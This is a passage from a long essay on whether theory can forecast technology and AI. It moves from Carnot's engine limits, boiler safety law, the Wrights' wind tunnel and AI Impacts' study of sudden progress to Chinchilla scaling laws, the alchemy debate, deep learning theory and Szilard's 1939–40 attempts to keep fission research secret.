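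In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate, and from 1850 Rudolf Clausius rebuilt the theory on that basis. de Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, sets out the steps. If an engine takes heat Q₁ from the boiler and gives Q₂ to the condenser, the difference becomes work, so its efficiency is 1 − Q₂/Q₁. For a perfect engine, the ratio Q₂/Q₁ depends only on the two temperatures. If a second perfect engine runs on the waste heat of the first, their ratios multiply. That is possible for every pair of engines only if the ratio is some number belonging to the cold temperature divided by the corresponding number for the hot one. Those numbers define the absolute temperature scale, which starts at −273°C. So

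maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

where Tc is the absolute temperature of the condenser and Th that of the boiler.

Thomson took the Fowey Consols boiler to be at 140°C and its condenser at 30°C, or 413 and 303 degrees on the absolute scale. The limit on efficiency is then 1 − 303/413, or 26.6%. The engine turned about 18.2% of the heat entering its boiler into work, which is two-thirds of that limit. (Thomson's own figure in 1849 was 57.5% of the limit, because he was still using Carnot's version of the theory.) Perfecting the engine at those temperatures could have saved at most a third of its coal. To do better, the owners needed a colder condenser or a hotter boiler. At 185°C, roughly the steam temperature in the best ships of 1890, the limit rises to about 34%.

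Builders now knew how much room for improvement was left and where to look for it. John Elder, a Glasgow engine builder, learned the new science from the circle around the engineering professor Macquorn Rankine and revived the two-cylinder engine for ships. By 1857, according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, Elder's ship *Valparaiso* was burning 25% less coal than an equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines.

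Theory was only partly responsible for that. Woolf and others had built two-cylinder engines decades earlier. Robert Thurston, the editor of the 1897 edition of Carnot, attributed their eventual success mainly to reduced condensation of steam on the cylinder walls. In simple engines, this condensation usually wasted 25–50% of the heat. Carnot's formula gives the maximum efficiency but does not predict this loss.

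### Exploding boilers

Thermodynamics gave builders a reason to use hotter steam, which meant higher pressure, but it didn't cover how much pressure a riveted iron boiler could stand. Boilers had been exploding for decades. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* reports that exploding steamboat engines had killed over 2,000 Americans by 1838. The House of Representatives had discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* says the proposal failed because the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers.

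The Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia mechanics and inventors, later spent six years investigating the explosions, partly funded by the US government's first grant for technical research. According to the lecture slides *Topics in Software Safety*, the Institute's reports corrected popular myths about boilers, gave guidelines for designing and building them, and recommended a law. Congress passed a weak one in 1838, and the explosions continued. A second law in 1852 introduced federal inspectors, pressure tests, a maximum working pressure and licences for engineers, and fewer people died. Boilers on land had no comparable national code until the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 1915.

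Making steam engines safe required largely different knowledge from making them powerful, and that knowledge came later, after many deaths had persuaded a government to pay for the research. If AI follows the same pattern, people will learn how to make models more capable well before they learn how the models fail.

### What the Wright brothers measured

Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their first gliders from published figures. The formula, as U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives it, was

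L = C × k × S × V²

L is the lift, S the area of the wing and V the speed of the air. The Smeaton coefficient, k, relates the speed of the wind to its pressure on a flat plate facing it. C, the lift coefficient, is the ratio of the wing's lift at a given angle to the force on such a plate of the same area. The Wrights used the accepted value of 0.005 for k (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour) and took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot.

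The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a wind of 15 miles per hour. NASA records that it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even when they tilted it much more steeply than planned. By their measurements, it produced a third of the predicted lift. Since lift rises with the square of the speed, the glider would have needed a wind of about 26 miles per hour to carry its intended load.

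From their flights, the Wrights worked out that k was nearer 0.0033 (the modern value is 0.00326). This error couldn't explain the whole shortfall, because changing k from 0.005 to 0.0033 lowers the predicted lift by only a third. They began to doubt Lilienthal's tables as well, and in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel to check them.

Inside the tunnel, a balance compared the lift of a model wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates. The wind speed and k affected both sides equally and cancelled out, so the balance gave the lift coefficient directly. The Wrights tested 38 model wings, each at many angles. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they were surprised to find by mid-December that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. But the tables described a wing of one shape, and the brothers had applied them to a shorter, broader wing with a different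 curve.

By October 1901 the Wright brothers were suspicious of other people's data. That month, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wondered whether the American scientist Samuel Langley had drawn a "corrected curve" only after seeing the tables it agreed with. The brothers also checked their own laboratory measurements of lift against real flights, and Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company credits them as the first to do so. They gave their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings with a better curve, and it flew much as they had predicted from their new tables.

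None of this explained why a wing produces lift, and the theory was only just taking shape in Europe. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Zhukovsky in 1906 independently related lift to the density of the air, its speed and its circulation, a measure of how strongly it flows around the wing. By 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had extended the theory to wings of limited length and could explain why long, narrow wings perform better, an advantage the Wrights had measured in 1901.

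A theory becomes more useful when designers work outside the conditions they measured. NASA notes that a value of the Smeaton coefficient holds at only one altitude, because lift depends on air density. At 3,000 metres the air is about a quarter thinner, so the coefficient would be about 0.0024. Early Wright aircraft never flew high enough for this to matter.

The Wrights had a formula for lift with roughly the right variables, but not a full theory that would have let them calculate a wing's lift from its shape. They filled in the unknown numbers by testing model wings, which was cheaper than building a new glider for every change and taught them more than whether a design flew. AI researchers similarly fit scaling laws to the errors of small models and use them to plan larger ones. The Wrights' experience suggests that such predictions can be accurate for machines close to those already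 tested, but deserve less trust for machines that differ more.

### A search for sudden jumps

The bomb, the steam engine and the aeroplane are too few to show how often technology advances suddenly, so the research group AI Impacts collected a larger sample. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result fell well outside it.

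They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were large and robust. Ten events produced those 14. The table shows some of the ten, and two smaller advances for comparison.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
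| *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, 1956 | Record airspeed | 19 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
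| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | under 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that earlier explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the earlier pace of two doublings per thousand years, those eleven further doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. If progress had been linear, the same jump would have taken about 3 million years, so the size of a jump in years of earlier progress depends heavily on which curve one fits to that progress.

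Aircraft improved much more smoothly than the 351-year jump suggests. Between 1903 and 1976, record airspeed made only one jump of more than ten years. The Wrights' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The first plane with enough range was about four times as fast as a ship.

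### What the base rate implies for AI

On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance per decade for any one measure. Of the new results in the same study, 1.4% were large, robust jumps. If an AI benchmark had four new records a year, that rate would give a 43% chance of at least one such jump in ten years. The rate per year is low partly because it includes long stretches of early history with few data.

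The researchers also chose trends they expected to contain jumps. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even so, Grace ended up thinking that large jumps were more common than she had expected, though still not very common.

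The choice of measure matters at least as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating, which fits the record of warships better. Atomic bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so there may have been no jump in cost. Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as size, with an average of 4.6 jumps for each of the 16 features, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. A builder can set a record in one feature by sacrificing others, and the *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years.

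The definition works badly for a field that is already moving fast. If some AI capability doubles every year, a 100-year jump would be an improvement of about 10^30 times, which is hardly possible. A three-year jump would be eightfold and might surprise everyone, yet it wouldn't count under the study's definition. The study's only two AI trends were chess, up to 2018, and image recognition, up to 2012. Neither had a jump of more than ten years, but they are weak evidence about today's language models.

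Researchers have long disagreed about whether the most powerful AI systems will arrive suddenly. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that slightly worse systems would come first and would already be transforming the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, which would still be much faster than any growth on record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a more abrupt change, compared self-improving AI to Fermi's reactor, in which a tiny increase in k, the neutron multiplication factor, turned a dying reaction into a growing one.

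The historical record supports treating gradual progress as the default, since 26 of the 38 trends had no large, robust jump even though the sample was chosen to find such jumps. But Yudkowsky's argument is about a threshold, and several of the jumps that did happen involved one, such as the critical mass needed for a nuclear explosion or the range needed to fly across the Atlantic.

Some of those jumps were predictable. Grace notes that a ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 flew at 288 knots. Anyone watching rockets improve could have seen that the first one to cross would break the record by a huge margin. The equivalent for AI is to watch for abilities that are improving quickly but aren't yet reliable enough to use.

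A sudden rise in spending can also produce a jump, as it probably did for the bomb. Such a jump is less likely in a field where several companies already spend heavily.

It isn't clear that weak theory makes jumps more likely. The atomic bomb came out of a strong theory, while steam engines improved mostly by increments without one. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance when cold enough, had a successful theory from 1957, but physicists understood it to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and in 1987 they found another that did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature then rose about 14 times as fast as before. Of the 15 trends in the study whose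 growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time, so a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

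## What theory can and cannot predict about AI systems

A strong theory helps a government that wants to buy a result by a deadline, though it doesn't rule out surprises. Martin and Halina opened their case against a Manhattan Project for AI with this point. They argued that the bomb's builders could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and had very little of it left to work out, whereas AI researchers don't know the principles behind intelligence in machines or animals, so a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment.

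They also objected that AI has no clear goal. The physicists knew that enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode, and after the New Mexico test everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. AGI has no agreed test, and biologists still argue about what would count as general intelligence in an animal. Martin and Halina accepted that a program for a single task, such as chess or face recognition, has a clear measure of success, but they saw such programs as separate projects, with no overarching one comparable to the bomb.

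The physics was less settled than they suggest. They date the discovery of the neutron to 1930, but James Chadwick found it in 1932. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, less than four years before the Manhattan Project began. Physicists went on measuring basic quantities throughout the war, and one of those measurements ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, date from 1943, so in 2019 they were older than nuclear physics was in 1942.

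The important difference between the two fields was theory rather than age. Physicists had a theory they could use to calculate an answer from a new measurement, and Frisch and Peierls estimated a critical mass only fifteen months after the discovery of fission. The equivalent question for AI is how much people can calculate before they train a model.

### Forecasting a model's average error

Martin and Halina published their essay in August 2019. The following January, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and weights. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind team that trained more than 400 models to find it:

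L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of error. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. That is 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. L is the average over a large body of text, and the formula divides it into parts:

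- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can be sure what a writer will put next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N weights.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs. Theoretical results for much simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their other constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

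From the same runs they predicted that the computing power behind Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, would have gone further in a model a quarter of the size with over four times as much text. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

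A model with that loss is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. For Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did have a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard collection, with reductions ranging from 3% on maths exercises to 16% on old books. Some of the gain may have come from a better training algorithm.

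In the earlier law, Kaplan's team recommended that ten times the computing power be used for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times. One reason for the difference was the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights, which developers normally shrink as training goes on. Kaplan's team shrank it on a schedule of the same length for every run, so results measured partway through a run looked worse than those of a shorter run that had completed its own schedule. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the advice to increase size faster than data. Most of the large models of the two years after the earlier law, including GPT-3 and Gopher, had too little training text for their size.

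### Errors in the law, and what they cost

The constants from 2022 were wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The usual fitting procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), starts a search from every point on a grid of possible constants (4,500 points for this formula) and keeps the best result. The original searches had stopped too early, and the published exponents were also rounded too coarsely. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

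| | Published fit (2022) | Re-estimated fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times Chinchilla's computing power, split equally between size and data | 1.86 | 1.92 |

The predictions for Chinchilla differ by only 2%, but the fits imply different best designs. For a fixed amount of computing power, the best design makes a × A/N^a equal to b × B/D^b; otherwise a developer could lower the loss by shifting computing power from size to data or back. With the published constants, these quantities are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so it would have needed more text. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that those constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, while Chinchilla had 20.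 With the corrected constants, both quantities are about 0.028, so Chinchilla was close to the best design. Its designers had also used two other methods, which indicated the right ratio.

The fits also give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the estimated minimum, E, in the published fit and 0.16 above it in the corrected one. Carnot derived a limit for steam engines from theory, but nobody has done the same for E, which is estimated as the value at which the fitted curve levels off.

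Mistakes in predicting the best size for a model are fairly cheap. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a shortcut that DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and others have used. Developers train models of several sizes with the same computing power, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is slightly lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place, and badly centred experiments make the error worse. For Meta's Llama 3, the shortcut overestimates the ideal amount of training text by about 60%. Czech, Xu and colleagues estimate that this would waste 6.5% of the computing power, or $1.4 million. The error is small compared with that of the British committee of 1941, which was wrong about the cost of a uranium plant by a factor of more than 40.

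Researchers are still changing the formula itself. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws. When fitted to a restricted set of runs, this version had about a sixth of the older formula's error on the most distant predictions. With the full set of runs, the two were about equally accurate on those predictions.

AI developers can estimate the loss a model will reach with a given amount of computing power, but not what a model with that loss will be able to do. The physicists of 1941 were in nearly the opposite position, since they had a good idea of what their bomb would do but a poor idea of what it would cost.

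Even the costs are predictable only for the final training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that most of the expense of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than final runs. They write that scaling laws, which were supposed to make those experiments cheap, "have yet to fully deliver".

Their own tests suggest why. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they couldn't find a law. With 64 combinations they found an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

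### Which abilities will appear

A model with a lower loss predicts text better in general. People who use or worry about the model want to know whether it can write a working program or plan a cyberattack. To forecast that, researchers look for a second formula that links the loss to scores on a particular test.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to see how often such a formula works. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. Scores on the rest were too noisy to use, showed no trend, got worse as models improved, changed direction partway, or stayed flat and then shot up. Forecasters worry most about the last pattern, because scores from small models don't reveal it in advance.

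The trends could also depend on details that should not matter. On one conversational question-answering test, one set of training data looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. A common-sense test showed an erratic trend in one project and a clean trend in another that used different answer choices.

These results come from small models and mostly from old tests. In one of the two projects, the models had 20 million to 1 billion weights, and their scores on a yes-or-no reading test showed no trend, perhaps only because the models were too similar. Scores did show a trend in the other project, whose models covered a wider range of losses. The researchers acknowledge that better methods may solve much of the problem.

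*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a separate neural network trained to forecast scores. The network's inputs are a model's accuracy so far in training and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard curve, and it also worked on types of model it hadn't been trained on. The method improves prediction but doesn't explain why scores rise. It also needs an existing test and some early scores, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

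Loss is still a useful guide to ability once someone has built and tested a model at that loss. Work that Lourie and colleagues rely on in *Small-Scale Experiments* found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. If one developer discovers that a model with a loss of 1.9 can do something alarming, another who trains on similar data can expect the same ability at that loss.

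All of this concerns the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on sample answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions. This later training strongly affects how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or tells users what they want to hear, but the scaling law has no term for it. A developer can train one copy of a model to refuse dangerous requests and another to comply, even though both copies have the same N, the same D and the same predicted loss.

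### The alchemy dispute

AI researchers argued publicly about the gap between practice and understanding well before chatbots became popular. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, won an award for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, in that its practitioners had many tricks that worked but little idea why.

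Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argues that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had the theory. Lenses came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. LeCun said complaining about AI was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because the field had neglected neural networks for more than ten years over the lack of a mathematical guarantee that training would succeed, although they often worked.

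The point about neglect is stronger because it identifies a real drawback of insisting on theory. The historical list is selective. It omits the atomic bomb and includes radio only because radio preceded information theory. James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves about twenty years before anyone produced them.

The two sides were closer than the exchange made them look. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important and said the problem was more about teaching than theory. He said newcomers saw whole models that worked as if by magic, and needed simple experiments and theorems to learn from. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up on Recht's website, explains that by "rigor" he and Recht mainly meant better experiments. They wanted researchers to isolate causes as a physicist would, instead of trying things until a benchmark score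 went up. In one of their examples of how fragile the methods could be, changing the order in which a computer added up numbers could send training to a very different result. They also withdrew one of their examples, which had turned out to be an ordinary software bug.

The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compared the state of machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, who gave that field its modern foundations. This precedent is less comforting than the steam engine, because trial and error works best when failures are visible. A mine owner could see at once whether an engine pumped more water, but a cipher can pass every test its designer thinks of and still be broken by a cleverer opponent.

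### Is a theory of deep learning forming?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues, makes the fullest recent case for optimism about theory. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) Simon and colleagues expect a theory resembling mechanics in physics, which would predict averages over a whole network rather than individual weights. One advantage is that researchers can record every weight and every step of training.

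Some of the evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. Without the steps that let it represent curved relationships, a network is a chain of multiplications. Its equations show that it learns stronger patterns in its data before weaker ones. Real networks often behave similarly, learning simple rules before complicated ones.

Theorists have partly explained some other regularities. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss in small steps. Suppose that in one direction the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature s, and the learning rate is r. Each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − rs. If s is more than 2/r, this factor is below −1, and the weights overshoot by more each time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. A curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1, so the distance grows by 10% with every step.

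On this simple picture, training should fail once the curvature passes the limit. In experiments, the curvature climbs to about 2/r and then stays near that value while the loss continues to fall. Theorists found that the overshooting itself pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature. Their equations closely match the path the weights take. The result is clearest for a form of training that uses all the data at every step, but large models train on random batches.

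The most useful result so far lets developers predict a good learning rate for a large network before they build it. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes as networks get wider, so developers can't copy it from a small model to a large one. Theorists studied what happens as the width goes to infinity. In that limit, scaling the network's output in the obvious way leaves its weights almost unchanged, and it learns no new internal features. A different scaling lets it keep learning them. With that scaling, the best learning rate is nearly the same at every width, so developers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths.

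Simon and colleagues also point out that quite different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If that is typical, one theory could cover many systems. But they acknowledge recent work showing the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday work and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science", which is close to what Rahimi said in 2017. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents of a scaling law from a description of the data and the network. Simon and colleagues list this among ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade.

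Sceptics say that competent people have looked for such a theory for decades without success. The group answers that large networks are recent, that many more scientists now study them, and that sciences usually take decades to form. These are reasonable points, but they give little cause to expect the theory soon.

The missing theory may be a theory of data, and this doubt is harder to answer. Most researchers think a scaling law's exponents depend largely on the structure of the training text, and nobody has a good mathematical description of human writing. The nuclear physicists didn't have a comparable problem, because every uranium-235 nucleus is the same. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and count it as part of the project, which makes the project much bigger.

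They also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and they expect human experts to remain involved. That reply looks weaker now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the objection concerns who will find the theory and how soon, and if anything it is a reason to expect one earlier.

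### Did the objection fail as a forecast?

Martin and Halina were right that the principles of intelligence were unknown and that AGI had no agreed test. Both are still true seven years after their essay. But they were mostly wrong about what this implied. Companies have spent far more on AI than the Manhattan Project cost, and that spending has produced very large gains in capability.

They called a crash programme risky but did not predict that AI would stall, and a risky investment can succeed. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had spent heavily on the same hope in the 1980s and failed. Someone in 2019 who knew only that the theory was weak had good reason to be cautious.

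A crash programme doesn't need a theory of what it is building if it has a reliable link between spending and results. Steam engineers had such a link in the monthly reports from the Cornish mines, and AI developers got theirs from scaling laws. A company that knows roughly how far the loss will fall with ten times the computing power can plan a budget, even if it can't explain why the loss falls.

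The essay's division of AI into general and narrow systems also failed. Predicting the next token is as clear a goal as winning at chess, with a score that anyone can check. Martin and Halina expected a goal like that to produce a system for one task. Next-token prediction instead produced systems that can translate, write programs and prove theorems, so developers could pursue general systems without first agreeing on how to define generality.

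The objection is right that AGI, unlike lower loss, is not a clear target, and no one knows how much a given reduction in loss contributes to reaching it. A government that funds a project to reach AGI by a certain year could estimate the loss its models would achieve, but it would have no good way to calculate whether that loss is low enough.

### Theory for building and theory for limiting risk

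Someone building a model can work from a rough forecast of its abilities, because they can test the model once it is finished. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to train or release has to know enough to rule out bad outcomes, including in situations that no one has tested.

Physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation. Scaling laws predict loss, which can hide rare, serious failures because it is an average. If a model goes badly wrong on one token in a million, and its loss on that token is 10 higher than it should be, the average rises by only 0.00001. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error on E, the irreducible loss, at 0.03, which is 3,000 times larger, so the failure would be too small to detect with any scaling law.

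The theory that Simon and colleagues describe wouldn't close this gap by itself. They say the work they survey favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That choice is sensible for people who want to train models efficiently, but a safety inspector needs nearly the reverse. They also place their theory furthest from the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals, comparing their theory to physics and that study to psychology.

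They do argue that a theory would help with safety indirectly. Regulators find it hard to write rules for a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could at least identify the variables that matter. For a steam boiler, the main variable was pressure. Inspectors could pump a boiler above its working pressure and see whether it held, without a theory of how iron cracks. No one has found a variable for AI that would allow a test with a similar safety margin.

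Theory could also support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers in that field usually assume that a network stores each concept or skill in a limited set of its parts. If a dangerous skill were instead spread thinly across the whole network, an inspector who checked only the expected place could miss it. Simon and colleagues therefore want to establish mathematically when the assumption holds.

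## Attempts to hold back research papers in physics, cryptography and AI

Frisch and Peierls could estimate a critical mass in 1940 because physicists in several countries had published the basic facts about fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had wanted to restrict such research even before fission was discovered. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in 1934. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) records that Britain's War Office refused to keep the patent secret but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936.

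The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard proposed a broader arrangement in 1935, under which physicists would share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought that Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanism he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and they thought secrecy had no place in science. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work.

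### The failed pact of 1939

Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether fission released the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

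On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might send a telegram asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No telegram came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. They were finishing their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication.

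When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot-Curie to give in eventually, because Columbia would be reading the French results while the French saw none of Columbia's. They left the decision to George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia, who took some time to decide.

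Szilard's friends used the delay to organise a pact. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, telegraphed a friend on the French team to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, to prove who had made each discovery first, but that the journals put off printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington that had also detected neutrons agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results, which left only the French to agree.

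They answered in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because American newspapers already had the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a few harmless neutrons that appear some seconds after fission. Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

Weart reconstructs the French team's reasons from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They worried that if someone else published first, they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. They also thought copies of privately circulated papers would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

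The French were wrong to assume that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure the neutrons, since only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Weart thinks they might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The French were right that the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, made of tons of natural uranium, was unlikely to be built for many years, if ever.

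On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and two groups of German scientists independently wrote to theirs. Both countries began official research on uranium, and the paper may have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their authorities. Columbia, meanwhile, had given up withholding its papers and asked the *Physical Review* to print them.

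### Near-complete censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued to. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a sacrifice for someone without a reputation, and suggested a fund to top up the salaries of young physicists who withheld their work. The government's uranium committee would not take charge of secrecy. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

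Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold his measurements of graphite, but Pegram now sided with Szilard. Publishing them might have corrected the Germans' mistake about graphite, but it might also have helped the British, who had followed a group of French refugees in preferring heavy water.

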